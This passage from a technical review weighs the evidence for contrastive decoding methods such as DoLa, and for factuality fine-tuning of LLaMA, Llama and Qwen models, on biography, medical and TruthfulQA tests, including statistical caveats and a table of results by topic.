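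Neither version gives error bars. If the share of correct facts has a standard deviation of 12 points across biographies, which is only a guess, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 3 points with 32 answers each and 1.5 with 125. DoLa's 1.9-point gain on the tuned LLaMA-7B's biographies could then easily be due to chance. Medical answers probably vary more, so the 3.9-point gain there may also be due to chance.

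The paper also does not report which candidate layers DoLa used, whether it kept the usual repetition penalty, or whether the ordinary answers came from greedy decoding, and these details could matter. If the ordinary answers were sampled, the plausibility constraint could have produced some of the gain without any contrast between layers.

### Contrasts built for tuned models

*Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (Hu, Han et al., 2025) argues that existing decoding methods, including model contrast and DoLa, ignore what a model learned in fine-tuning. It says these methods therefore often help fine-tuned models less, or even make them worse, but it offers no experiment or citation for this. Model contrast did help Llama 2's chat versions less than its base versions, but the chat versions had been instruction-tuned rather than trained for a specific task or for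 factuality.

Hu and colleagues compared their method with only one other decoding method, the one from *TaD* (2024), which is also designed for fine-tuned models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy averaged over eight commonsense tests was 75.5% after fine-tuning alone, 76.2% with the *TaD* method and 77.1% with their own.

Their own method contrasts a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. They train the model briefly, then adjust its logits according to how its predictions differ from the original model's. A plausibility constraint with α = 0.1 limits the adjustment. Without it, the model wrote strings of exclamation marks, and almost none of its answers were truthful.

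The adjustment is meant to strengthen the effect of training. The formula as printed has the opposite sign, so at a positive strength it lowers the token scores that training raised. But Hu and colleagues estimate the strength from labeled examples, so it can be negative, which would restore the intended direction.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA with three models, each fine-tuned in four ways on questions from the same benchmark. The share of written answers that were both true and informative rose in all twelve cases, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. MC2 also rose in all twelve, by 1.5 to 12.8 points, but MC1 rose in only six and fell in five. On Llama 3.1 8B, MC1 fell by 4 to 7 points in three of the four cases. DoLa's early results on the larger LLaMA models showed a similar gap between MC1 and MC2. The gains on written answers are more reliable evidence, but they are very small.

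This is still the closest recent test of combining contrastive decoding with training for truthfulness. Unlike the 2023 test, it used correct answers instead of preferences for training, and a contrastive method other than DoLa.

### Questions outside the training topics

Contrastive decoding might be more useful on tasks where the gains from factuality tuning don't carry over. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on factuality preferences for biographies with several algorithms. Nearly all of them improved the biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other tests, including open-ended requests, questions with false premises and short questions about particular people or things.

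Tian and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem. They tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on one topic and tested it on the other. Each cell gives the percentage of facts that were correct.

| Topic tested | Ordinary chat model | DoLa | Tuned on the other topic | Tuned on the same topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 77.4 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| Medical questions | 61.9 | 62.4 | 63.5 | 66.7 |

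Tuning on the other topic gained only about as much as DoLa on biographies and 1.1 points more than DoLa on medical questions. The comparison in the third and fourth columns is closer to everyday use than the large gains from tuning on the same topic, because most users ask about topics that the tuning did not cover. Tian and colleagues did not apply DoLa to the models tuned on the other topic.

No published study appears to have tested SLED, context contrast or smaller-model contrast on a model tuned with factuality preferences. None appears to have tested DoLa on such a model with more than 7 billion parameters, or on a reasoning model.
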